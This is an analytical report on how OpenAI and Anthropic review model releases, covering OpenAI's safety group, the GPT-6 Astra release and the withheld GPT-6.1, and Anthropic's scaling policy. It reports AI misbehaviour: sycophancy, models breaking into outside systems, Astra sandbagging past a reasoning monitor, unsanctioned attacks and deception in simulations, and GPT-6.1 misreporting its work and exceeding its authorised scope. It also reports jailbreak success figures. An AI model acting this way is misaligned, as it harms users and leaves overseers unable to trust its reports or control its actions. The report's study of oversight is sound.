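Nine months after Held's promise, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to test its models. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). They said the tests had become less thorough and had fewer resources. Testers had six months for GPT-4, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes a current tester who called the change "reckless". Many outlets repeated the story, but they were all summarising the Financial Times report.

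The comparison with GPT-4 is a bit unfair, because testers in 2022 had to invent many of their methods, whereas by 2025 they could reuse old tests and automate many of them. OpenAI was also releasing models more often, with smaller differences between them. A test that takes a week can be as good as one that used to take months. But this explains only why testing got faster, and the newspaper's sources said it had also got worse.

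The report concerned o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released a few days later. OpenAI wrote in the system card that the SAG had reviewed the test results and found o3 and the smaller o4-mini below the High threshold in all three risk areas. That statement confirms that the group reached a decision, but not how long it had to make one.

### GPT-4.1 and the missing system card

OpenAI released GPT-4.1, a family of models with improved programming skills, on April 14, 2025, without a system card. A spokesperson said GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" and so wouldn't get one, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025).

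A model released without a card may still have been reviewed, but outsiders can't tell what the reviewers received, how long they had or whether they changed anything.

OpenAI's argument is reasonable for the most severe risks, because a model that can't do anything more dangerous than the models people already use probably won't help anyone build a weapon. OpenAI also pointed out that GPT-4.1 introduced no new ways of interacting with a model, as TechCrunch's *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT* reported. But a model can be easier to misuse than its predecessor without being much more capable.

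SplxAI, which sells security testing for AI, set up GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o as financial advice chatbots with the same 11 security rules and ran more than 1,000 simulated cases. GPT-4.1 was three times as likely as GPT-4o to go off topic and allow deliberate misuse, according to CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing*.

The test put GPT-4.1 at somewhat of a disadvantage, because SplxAI had written the instructions for the older model and OpenAI had warned that the new one needed more explicit ones. Adding OpenAI's recommendations to the old instructions didn't help, but writing new ones from scratch did, which took SplxAI's specialists four to five hours. An ordinary business would more likely have reused its old instructions, and OpenAI could have warned against that in a system card.

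When CyberScoop asked about the policy, OpenAI cited version 2's rule on which deployments need the full process. But OpenAI has described o3 and o4-mini, released two days after GPT-4.1, as the first launch under version 2. So GPT-4.1 was probably released under the beta, when the rule OpenAI cited in its defense didn't yet apply.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, made the fair criticism that OpenAI should have been clearer that its new policy dropped a commitment to test fine-tuned models. He wrote that people could disagree about whether the company needed to do that testing, and that dropping a commitment was better than keeping it and not following it.

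OpenAI responded to the wider criticism by launching a Safety Evaluations Hub and promising to publish its internal test results more often, TechCrunch reported. That gives the public more scores, but people can't learn from them who reviewed a model or what the reviewers objected to.

### The update that flattered users

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Staff noticed the problem over the weekend, changed the system prompt on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

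OpenAI then published an unusually frank explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Before the launch, automated tests of the model's skills and behaviour had generally looked good, and a small trial group of users had liked the update. Some of the expert staff who try out each new model had said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style than about flattery. The launch process included no test for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while.

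OpenAI therefore had to weigh good metrics against a few people's unease. It launched because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call". It wrote that "we" decided, without naming a person or committee. The SAG may well have had no part in the decision, since nobody would have expected a personality change to cause the kind of mass harm the Preparedness Framework covers.

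More time for the same tests probably wouldn't have helped. One likely cause of the flattery was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI uses the same kind of ratings to judge its user trials, so a model trained partly to please users would tend to do well in them.

The staff testers were the only people known to have noticed anything wrong, and their doubts carried little weight in the process. OpenAI's "blocking" safety tests, which could stop a launch, dealt mostly with malicious users. The company tracked problems such as deception over time but didn't usually block a launch because of them.

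In response, OpenAI promised to block launches over a model's behaviour, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the metrics look good. It also said it would test for sycophancy, let some volunteers try certain models early, and announce even minor updates along with their known limitations.

OpenAI did broaden at least some of its tests. It wrote in the GPT-5.1 system card, from November 2025, that its standard checks before release now included signs of psychosis or mania in users and unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT. Its promise to block a launch on a tester's judgment is harder to keep, and OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a case where it did so.

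### What the SAG advised in November 2025

Most of OpenAI's early references to the SAG gave only the group's conclusion. In 2025, for example, OpenAI wrote that the group had recommended treating the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High capability in biology.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) gives much more detail about the review of that model, a programming model from November 2025. The SAG had to decide whether the model had High capability in cybersecurity, meaning it could remove the bottlenecks that keep attackers from operating on a large scale. According to the card, the group looked at all the evidence and recommended against the High label, but acknowledged that the model was meaningfully better at hacking than earlier ones. It also advised leadership to make the cybersecurity tests harder, speed up work on safeguards, make sure outside testers were drawing out a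 model's full ability, and consider other ways of assessing cyber harm.

The advice about outside testers addressed a weakness in the evidence. OpenAI's own tests showed a large improvement, which it attributed mainly to compaction, a technique that lets a model keep working on a task after it has filled its working memory. But the security firm Irregular had found the model about as good as GPT-5 at hacking, or slightly worse. Irregular had access to compaction but little time to experiment with it, so its result probably understated the danger, and someone who only skimmed the conclusions could easily have found it reassuring.

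OpenAI appears to have acted on the advice. Three months later, Irregular tested GPT-5.3-Codex with compaction switched on and with techniques meant to maximize its performance. OpenAI had also added harder scenarios to its simulated networks, such as evading security software. These changes match the SAG's requests fairly closely, though staff may have planned them anyway.

### Known weaknesses in GPT-5.3-Codex

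GPT-5.3-Codex, released on February 5, 2026, was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. It passed the warning threshold on all three of the company's main hacking tests, so OpenAI applied the label as a precaution, without being sure the model deserved it. The label brought stricter safeguards, including automatic monitoring of conversations and identity checks for people who often use the riskier abilities.

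OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) shows that the SAG had a detailed Safeguards Report to work from, including information too sensitive to publish. Even the public summary reports many safeguard failures. Hired testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, tricks that work on many harmful requests, and found six complete ones. In a separate exercise, they found 132 cases where the monitor failed to block something it should have.

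OpenAI judged the jailbreaks "not blocking" and decided to fix them later. It reasoned that the monitor is only one of several safeguards, and that people who get past it can still lose their accounts. It also thought the exercise showed how much effort a jailbreak takes.

The last point isn't very convincing. A complete jailbreak took about 230 hours on average, but OpenAI observed that the more skilled groups were faster, and skilled attackers are the ones to worry about. The UK's AI Security Institute developed its own universal jailbreak in about ten hours. With up to 200 attempts per request, it got harmful answers to about 78% of the requests. But sending the same forbidden request 200 times gives the company many chances to notice. A careful reviewer could have approved this release, but the card includes only the SAG's finding that the safeguards were sufficient, not how the group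 weighed these results.

The Preparedness Framework could be read as requiring safeguards against misalignment whenever OpenAI uses a model with High cyber capability internally. OpenAI conceded in the card that its internal monitoring wouldn't meet that standard, because it checked the model's actions only after the fact. It wrote that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that can also work independently for long periods. It had no robust test for that ability. According to Fortune (2026), outside experts claimed that OpenAI had broken its own policy, but the company disputed this.

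OpenAI may have read the policy as its drafters intended, but a company shouldn't settle what a rule means in the same document that announces a model the stricter reading would have covered. OpenAI could at least have said whether the SAG had considered the question.

### GPT-5.5 and the time outside testers get

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on April 23, 2026. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) again gives the SAG's conclusion on the cyber safeguards in one sentence. It also reports that the UK institute found a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the institute couldn't verify the final safeguards because of a configuration error in the version OpenAI sent back.

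OpenAI released the model anyway. Its other outside testers had confirmed that the final safeguards blocked all the serious cyber jailbreaks they had found and verified. That confirmation is useful, but blocking known attacks is easier than making new ones hard to find, and the institute had just shown that it was good at finding new ones. Waiting for it to try again would have been an easy precaution. Nobody has said whether the SAG suggested waiting.

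Outside testers are more independent than the SAG, and the cards give some idea of how much time the testers had. METR, in the table below, is a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own, and SecureBio is a nonprofit that works on biological risks.

| Model | Tester | Reported time | Limits of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | METR | Two weeks | May not have made full use of compaction |
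| GPT-5.3-Codex | UK AI Security Institute | About 10 hours to develop a jailbreak | Needed repeated attempts |
| GPT-5.5 | SecureBio | April 2 to 9 | Tested slightly different versions from the one released |
| GPT-5.5 | UK AI Security Institute | Six hours to develop a jailbreak | Could not verify the final safeguards |

The institute's figures cover only the hours spent on one attack, and it may have had access for much longer. The other two periods are much closer to the "days" in the Financial Times report than to GPT-4's six months. But SecureBio finished two weeks before the launch, which gave OpenAI some time to act on its findings. OpenAI has also let some outside testers use models without the usual safeguards and read a model's reasoning directly. It has still not published how long the SAG itself spends on a release.

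None of the cards for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.5 mentions a disagreement within the SAG or between the SAG and leadership. Since OpenAI writes the cards, this is very weak evidence that there wasn't one. The advice from November 2025 shows that the company can publish some of the SAG's concerns without obvious harm.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes the safeguard testing for the next model, GPT-5.6, as more intensive than for any earlier release. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on a single high-end chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. It also began with a limited preview for a small group of partners, which it said was at the US government's request. One of the clearest limits on a release in this period therefore came from outside the company.

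## Why did OpenAI release GPT-6 Astra and withhold GPT-6.1 Astra?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, even though it was the first model the company had rated Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI argued that the model behaved better than its predecessor and that several layers of safeguards would contain the remaining risk. On September 28 it withheld the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because that model was less honest with users and more likely to exceed its instructions. OpenAI has said that the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and company leadership took part in the first decision, but nobody seems to have said publicly who made the second.

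### The sequence of events

Most of the dates up to September 3 come from OpenAI's own posts. The Associated Press article *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) covers the events of late September.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI models under test break into the systems of Hugging Face, and OpenAI later pauses some training for two weeks |
| August 7 | OpenAI announces that it can't rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra |
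| August 18 | It explains how it is slowing development and promises to change the Preparedness Framework |
| August 28 | It restarts a large training run |
| September 1 | It rates Astra Critical and calls the safeguards sufficient for release |
| September 3 | It releases GPT-6 Astra |
| Week of September 21 | It pauses training of its most advanced models again |
| September 28 | It confirms that it won't release GPT-6.1 Astra |
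| Mid-November | It releases GPT-6.2 Astra |

### The summer pause and the Critical rating

OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face. Constantin reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. Afterwards OpenAI suspended research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or reach the internet, and reviewed each one to decide which could safely resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. This was the first time OpenAI had paused any part of AI development over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

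OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". This is hard to reconcile with its later statement that it paused training after the incident to harden its systems. OpenAI probably meant that Astra's test results were also a reason. It didn't credit the SAG or the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) with the pause in any of its posts from August 7 to September 1, so the pause isn't evidence that either body acted.

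Based on a few days of test results and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded on the evening of August 6 that it couldn't rule out Critical capability in Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It also paused any internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules.

Fortune wrote that the Preparedness Framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at this point, to allow time for more safeguards. OpenAI paused only the larger training runs for future versions of Astra and continued smaller ones under the new controls. A partial pause could satisfy the rule in version 2 of the framework on safeguards during development if every run that continued had them. OpenAI says they did, but nobody outside the company seems to have confirmed it.

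A model counts as Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a general goal. To test this, OpenAI's experts had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating system in a laboratory, and supervised it without suggesting ideas. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra succeeded against the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that the browser copy lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to defeat the official version. Astra defeated the operating system's protections within 12 hours.

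Irregular also saw a large improvement. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. But Irregular observed no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

OpenAI could have used Irregular's result to argue for the lower rating, High, since a browser and an operating system are hardly "many" systems. It deserves credit for choosing the stricter rating, Critical, although either rating allowed it to release the model.

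### Did OpenAI update its rules first?

OpenAI had expected to replace version 2 before the launch, but it doesn't seem to have announced a finished replacement by then. It rated Astra Critical under the same definition it had used on August 7, and cleared it for release under version 2's test for safeguards.

In OpenAI's defence, an expectation is weaker than a promise, and the decisive test results arrived within only a few days. The company also changed a lot in practice without waiting for a new document. For example, it now requires monitoring whenever Astra uses tools, which it estimates adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work.

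Still, there was a good reason to write the rules first, because people who set a standard in advance don't know which product will fail it. OpenAI instead worked out what a Critical model needs while it had one waiting to launch.

### The published case for release

OpenAI had to deal with two dangers. Criminals might use Astra to attack well-protected systems, and Astra might break into something without being asked to.

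OpenAI relied on several layers of protection against criminals. It trained Astra to refuse harmful hacking requests, and it uses automated classifiers to find and block dangerous answers that the model gives anyway. Accounts that look risky get stricter refusals. OpenAI also released Astra first to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT customers to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cyber features at first.

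When testers asked Astra to show that software flaws were exploitable, it completed 2.4% of the tasks under the ordinary safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for people who defend computer systems. Much of the protection therefore depends on how well OpenAI checks who joins the programme.

OpenAI relied mainly on alignment to guard against unauthorised actions by the model itself, and it published comparisons with GPT-5.6 Sol. The first row below comes from OpenAI's September 1 post, and the others come from the system card.

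| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused jailbreak attempts for hacking help | 59% | 91.5% |
| Tried to get around a safety monitor that had blocked an action | 5% | 0% |
| Saw a warning or barrier and looked for a way past it | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked off-limits systems during very hard hacking tasks | 55.4% | 0% |
| Caused a misaligned outcome in workplace tasks, with the default instructions | 8.0% | 3.0% |

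OpenAI deliberately made several of these tests difficult and ran many of them without the safeguards applied to customers' conversations, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. The comparison is more informative, and it strongly favours Astra. OpenAI also simulated how Astra would have handled OpenAI employees' programming tasks, and found about half as many of the more serious signs of misalignment as with GPT-5.6 Sol.

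The second layer is an automated monitor that checks Astra's written reasoning and actions and can pause or end a conversation. It runs while Astra is working, so Astra may do something harmful before the monitor stops it. For some requests from programmers, OpenAI can send an alert but can't stop the conversation automatically.

The case for release is weakest on monitoring. In its *Safety overview* (2026), published on launch day, OpenAI said that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor and listed this among the most important facts about the launch. In one experiment, researchers told Astra to deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that saw only the model's reasoning caught less than 11% of Astra's deliberate mistakes, but nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried this covertly, "we would likely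 be unable to catch it reliably".

A review before release depends heavily on test scores, which could be worthless if the model can hide its abilities. This risk was probably small for Astra's cyber rating, because the model did well enough to get the highest rating. The risk is more relevant to AI research, where OpenAI found that Astra stayed below the High threshold. But Astra hid its abilities only when researchers told it to, and OpenAI reported no sign that it did so on its own. In a different experiment, a monitor that could also see the model's actions caught every successful attack on an off-limits system.

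OpenAI wrote in the system card that an internal Safeguards Report informed the SAG's recommendation and leadership's finding that the safeguards were sufficient. It didn't mention the SSC in that passage and, as with GPT-5.5, gave no details of the SAG's review. Two days earlier, it had announced its conclusions without mentioning the SAG.

After the launch, OpenAI kept correcting what it had published. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that the company changed several evaluation figures in its announcement within about a day. On September 9, OpenAI expanded the card's discussion of the limits of its alignment tests, adding that a test without failures doesn't prove that a model is reliable elsewhere. These changes suggest that OpenAI hadn't finished checking its public account when it released the model, but they don't show that the SAG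 received wrong figures. It is unclear whether the SAG had the fuller caveats when it made its recommendation.

### What the UK AI Security Institute found

The UK AI Security Institute briefly examined Astra before the launch. It found that Astra could solve much harder mathematical problems than GPT-5.6 Sol without writing out its reasoning, and was better at controlling what its written reasoning contained. Astra followed instructions about this 93% of the time, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both abilities could help a model evade a monitor that reads its reasoning. The institute didn't test whether Astra evaded such a monitor, and it couldn't complete its tests of Astra as an agent that carries out tasks with tools.

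On September 28, twenty-five days after the release, the institute published more worrying results. In simulations, Astra "conducted a range of unsanctioned attack activities" and did so more often than earlier OpenAI models, according to *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026), an article on the AI news site Transformer. Its behaviour included deceiving software developers and tampering with shared software.

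However, Astra often seemed to know that it was in a simulation, and a model that thinks nothing is real may do things it wouldn't do otherwise, much as people do in video games. Robert Kirk, who leads the institute's alignment red team, replied that the behaviour was still concerning because the model's reasoning was uncertain and it attacked even "targets it stated were real". This is a good reply, though it's hard to know how much a model's statements reveal about what it believes is real.

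These results seem to conflict with OpenAI's finding that Astra was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Both could be correct, because a model can improve on one set of tests and get worse on another. OpenAI had cautioned that its test with off-limits systems covered only two planted targets in unusually hard tasks, and so gave limited evidence about anything else.

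The institute's results weaken the case for approving Astra's release, because OpenAI had called alignment its primary protection, and an outside tester then found a setting in which Astra was worse than older models. The results don't prove that the release was wrong, since they come from simulations and it is unclear how many of the attacks OpenAI's monitoring of real customers would have stopped. The SAG should have had results like these before it made its recommendation, but nobody seems to have said whether it did.

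### What was wrong with GPT-6.1

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The Wall Street Journal was the first to report that the company had dropped the plan after researchers raised concerns during internal testing. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the newspaper that the model had become worse than its predecessor in two ways.

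The first was deception. GPT-6.1 sometimes misled users about what it had done. For example, a programmer might read that the model had tested some code when it hadn't. The second was what OpenAI calls "scope authorization". The model would continue a task without asking for permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

The two faults are worse together, because a user can't correct an agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did. But GPT-6.1 was also better than earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. Jain told the Associated Press that it had become more persistent, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. Persistence and overreach may be hard to separate in training, since a model that learns to keep going despite obstacles may also keep going when it lacks permission.

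Jain said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", but OpenAI doesn't seem to have published the bar or the model's scores. It isn't publicly known how often GPT-6.1 deceived users or how much worse it was than GPT-6.

News outlets also disagreed about what OpenAI had decided. Beaumont called it a delay, while Zeff wrote that OpenAI was scrapping the release. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* said in its summary that the company had chosen not to release the model. "Delay" is probably misleading for GPT-6.1, because OpenAI said it would focus on making future models safer. But according to Jackson, OpenAI planned to build later versions of GPT-6 from the same base model, so it was giving up one version and keeping most of the investment.

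### Who decided?

According to the reports, researchers raised the concerns and Jain explained the decision. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026), which draws on a New York Times article, likewise attributes the explanation to Jain and the decision to OpenAI. None of these accounts names the SAG, the chief executive or the SSC as the decision-maker.

Under the formal process, the SAG would make a recommendation and leadership would decide, unless the SSC stepped in. But Jain's team may well have withdrawn the model before any of them formally reviewed it. Zico Kolter, the SSC's chair, described two delays under oath in May, but this one came later.

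The decision to withhold GPT-6.1 is consistent with OpenAI's reasons for releasing GPT-6. OpenAI had defended that release largely by arguing that GPT-6 was better aligned than its predecessor. GPT-6.1 was more capable than GPT-6, and presumably just as dangerous in the wrong hands, but less well aligned, so OpenAI could not have made the same argument for it. The decision also fits OpenAI's promise, after the sycophantic GPT-4o update, to block launches over a model's behaviour. But GPT-6.1 had done badly on tests, so the decision doesn't show whether OpenAI would block a launch on a tester's hunch alone.

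### Careful testing or public pressure?

One reading is that the review worked. Staff tested the model and reported specific faults, and OpenAI gave up a launch that was only days or weeks away. It did so the day before its annual developer conference, where a new model would have been welcome. Jackson noted that some users responded by promising to switch to Anthropic's models. In May 2024, by contrast, OpenAI had fitted its tests of GPT-4o into a single week to keep to a launch date.

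The other reading is that management was responding to bad publicity. A week earlier, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorisation. It then paused training of its most advanced models and said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". The pause came less than a month after it restarted its large training run under supposedly stricter rules, although some of the incidents may have happened before those rules took effect. Sam Altman was calling for the industry to slow down, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump on September 29. Releasing a model with known problems of deception and overreach would have been very awkward at that point.

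The announcement was probably not a publicity stunt, though some people would call it one because a model too dangerous to release sounds impressive. Jackson expected this accusation and answered, fairly convincingly, that investors were reacting badly to talk of unsafe models, which OpenAI must have known before it made the announcement. Jain's explanation was that the model misreports its own work, which a company would be unlikely to say if it wanted to boast about the model's power.

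The timing doesn't show whether testing or pressure mattered more, and both could have contributed. The researchers could have found real faults that OpenAI would have tolerated under less pressure. A comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol would help, because OpenAI had released that model even though it misrepresented its programming work about four times as often as GPT-6 did in OpenAI's tests. If GPT-6.1 was worse than GPT-6 but still more honest than GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI had raised its standard, possibly because more capable models need a higher one or because it was under pressure. If GPT-6.1 was worse than both, it would have failed even by the older standard. OpenAI could show which was the case by publishing a chart that compares the three models.

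The testing probably did matter. The faults were specific, researchers raised them internally, and many employees would know if Jain had invented them. Pressure probably made it easier for management to accept the result. GPT-6.1 is therefore the clearest public case of OpenAI's own safety tests stopping a major release, but it is only weak evidence about the SAG or the SSC because nobody has said that either took part.

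On September 28, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra for overreaching, and the UK institute published its findings about GPT-6 Astra's own overreaching. The next day, OpenAI added a section to the GPT-6 system card about "dots", a line of always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra. The institute's results were a reason to look at GPT-6 again before giving it more independence, and OpenAI doesn't seem to have said whether anyone did. OpenAI might reply that GPT-6 had done much better than GPT-6.1 in OpenAI's own tests and that the company monitors the agents.

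### Should OpenAI make this decision alone?

Jackson thought that OpenAI had probably made the right call and deserved credit for it, but that no private company should make that decision. One reason was that OpenAI had repeatedly failed to contain its models and had seemingly taken weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data. The broader reason was that companies have an incentive to release quickly, because having the best model on the market is worth a great deal of money and competitors can take advantage of any delay. Even if OpenAI keeps behaving sensibly, companies that are further behind have more reason to take risks. Jackson wanted governments to be able to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

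A government could also get such decisions wrong or delay useful models. It would depend on the developer for much of its evidence, and an official with less access than OpenAI's researchers might have missed GPT-6.1's faults. But this is mostly a reason to keep internal reviews alongside outside ones. The two Astra decisions support Jackson fairly well. OpenAI's staff caught the problems with GPT-6.1, but the most serious public evidence against GPT-6 came from a government institute after customers already had the model.

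### Did GPT-6.2 fix the faults?

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks after it withheld GPT-6.1. The new version number doesn't show that the company had fixed the problems, but seven weeks may have been enough time to fix them, since it could retrain the same base model instead of starting again.

The best check is to compare GPT-6.2 with GPT-6 on the faults that Jain named. The relevant tests for deception measure how often a model misreports its programming work and how often it fails to admit that its search tool is unavailable. GPT-6 did about ten times better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the search test. The relevant tests for scope involve barriers and off-limits systems. In these tests, GPT-6 looked for a way past a barrier in 19% of cases and never attacked an off-limits system.

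On September 22, OpenAI said it had updated some of its alignment tests, and it published new results for GPT-6 on the revised versions. GPT-6.2's scores should be compared with those results, because a difference from the launch-day figures could come from the changes to the tests rather than the model. Even if GPT-6.2 clearly improved on GPT-6, readers couldn't tell how far GPT-6.1 had fallen short unless OpenAI also published GPT-6.1's scores.

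## What does Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer decide?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) approves decisions to develop and release models under the Responsible Scaling Policy, and makes the most important ones jointly with the chief executive, Dario Amodei. On paper, the RSO has more power than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which can only make recommendations. But both people known to have held the post are co-founders of Anthropic, so they were reviewing their own company's models.

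### How the job grew

The first version of the policy (Anthropic, 2023) created the RSO mostly as a compliance officer. The RSO had to make sure that staff carried out the company's commitments, and to report any deficiencies to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) every quarter. The policy gave the officer no stated power to approve releases. It also didn't mention the RSO in its instructions for the worst case, in which a model passed the next danger level during training. Staff would then lock down the model's weights, and a group including the chief executive and the head of information security would consider deleting them.

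Version 1 relied more on test scores than on anyone's judgement. For example, a model that succeeded at 50% of a list of tasks related to surviving and copying itself without human help needed stricter protections, and Anthropic had to pause training if those weren't in place. If staff concluded that a test was too cautious, they had to write new tests and get the board to approve the change before training resumed.

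In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the fixed tests with a written argument that a model was safe enough, which the chief executive and the RSO would judge. It said its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance. A critic discussing *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* on the forum LessWrong objected that safety measures now depended on "the personal judgment of Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan", the new RSO. The critic later withdrew part of the complaint, accepting that version 1 hadn't fully specified its tests in advance either. The rest is fair, because whether a model is "sufficiently far" from a threshold is a matter of opinion, while other people can check a score of 50%.

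| Version | RSO alone | RSO with the chief executive | Board and LTBT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Makes sure staff carry out the policy | No joint decisions specified | Both receive test results and quarterly reports; the board approves policy changes after consulting the LTBT |
| 2.0 to 2.2, from October 2024 | Approves training and deployment decisions; can order full tests; interprets the policy | Decide whether a model is below a threshold, whether its safeguards suffice and how to release it | Both hear of a decision to proceed before the company acts on it |
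| 3.0, February 2026 | Approves development and deployment decisions; interprets the policy | Approve Risk Reports and the plans that follow from them | Both hear promptly after approval; both must approve if comparison with other developers plays a major role |
| 3.4, July 2026 | As in 3.0 | As in 3.0 | As in 3.0, but the LTBT also gets regular briefings, can request outside reviews and approves the reviewers |

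### One decision under version 2

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) sets out the joint decision step by step, and the company's changelog lists no change to this procedure since version 2.0.

Staff would first compare the new model with the last one that had a full assessment. The new model would also need a full assessment if it had at least four times the "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with better training methods, or if six months of other improvements had accumulated. The Responsible Scaling Officer could also order a full assessment without asking anybody.

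The assessment had to cover how people might misuse the model, what it could do without its safety training, and how much better it might get before the next round of tests. Anthropic wanted to finish the tests and reach a decision within about a month.

Staff then wrote a Capability Report, in which they argued that the model was far enough below each capability threshold, such as the ability to give someone with a basic science education significant help with a biological weapon. They also recommended how to handle the release. Other internal teams commented on the report, but mainly to help Anthropic improve its future methods. High-stakes decisions were the only ones on which the two executives would "likely" ask for comments first.

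The report went to Amodei and the RSO. If they accepted the staff's case, the model could keep the company's basic safeguards, known as AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2). If they also decided to release the model, they had to send their decision, the report and the comments to the board and the LTBT "before moving forward". Directors and trustees could then object, but the executives didn't need their consent. The policy also set no minimum time between the notice and the release, so the directors might have had little time to read the papers.

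If the executives rejected the case, Anthropic had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold, even if nobody had shown that it had. This was one of the best features of version 2, because uncertainty led to stricter safeguards. Staff would put the ASL-3 safeguards in place and describe them in a Safeguards Report, and the same two executives would decide whether the safeguards were good enough. If the safeguards weren't ready, the executives could approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking certain answers. If no interim measure was adequate, Anthropic had to withdraw the model.

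The procedure doesn't cover a disagreement between the chief executive and the RSO. The natural reading is that both must agree, which would let the RSO veto a release. The RSO's separate duty to approve deployment decisions supports this reading. But where the policy is unintentionally ambiguous, Anthropic follows the judgement of the RSO "or" the chief executive, and the two might disagree about whether the RSO has a veto.

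### What changed in version 3

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced both kinds of report with the Risk Report, which covers public models and some internal ones. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still make the final decisions on whether the assessment is adequate and on any resulting plans for development or release.

The most important change is the question they have to answer. Under version 2, Anthropic had to restrict a model if it couldn't show that its safeguards met a required standard. Under version 3, it explains whether a model's benefits to the world justify its risks, and it can go ahead even if it acknowledges that the risks are significant. Reasonable people could disagree about that given the same evidence, so the outcome depends much more on who is deciding. The old standard wasn't completely firm, though, because Anthropic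 had reserved the right in a footnote to lower its safeguards if a competitor reached a threshold without equivalent protection.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund largely accept Anthropic's reasons for the change. One reason is that the old rules discouraged the company from admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, since this could mean very expensive safeguards or a pause. An RSO can now report a danger without having to stop the release, which probably makes reports franker but doesn't reduce the danger itself.

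Directors and trustees may also hear about decisions later, because the executives must inform them "promptly" after approving a Risk Report but no longer have to do so before the company acts.

The written procedure is even less detailed for a model released between two Risk Reports. If Anthropic publishes a report in June and releases a significantly more capable model in August, it has to publish an analysis of the new model's risks, and the RSO has to approve "relevant" deployment decisions. But the steps for a Risk Report, including joint approval and notice to the board and the LTBT, don't explicitly apply to that analysis, though Anthropic may well follow them anyway.

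Version 3.0 also required "separate internal reviewers" to look for weaknesses in each Risk Report. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) commits the company only to asking for "comprehensive internal feedback". Anthropic described its April edits, which included a change to how it uses this feedback, as mostly clarifications. But the new wording no longer prevents authors from reviewing their own report.

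### What the Long-Term Benefit Trust can do

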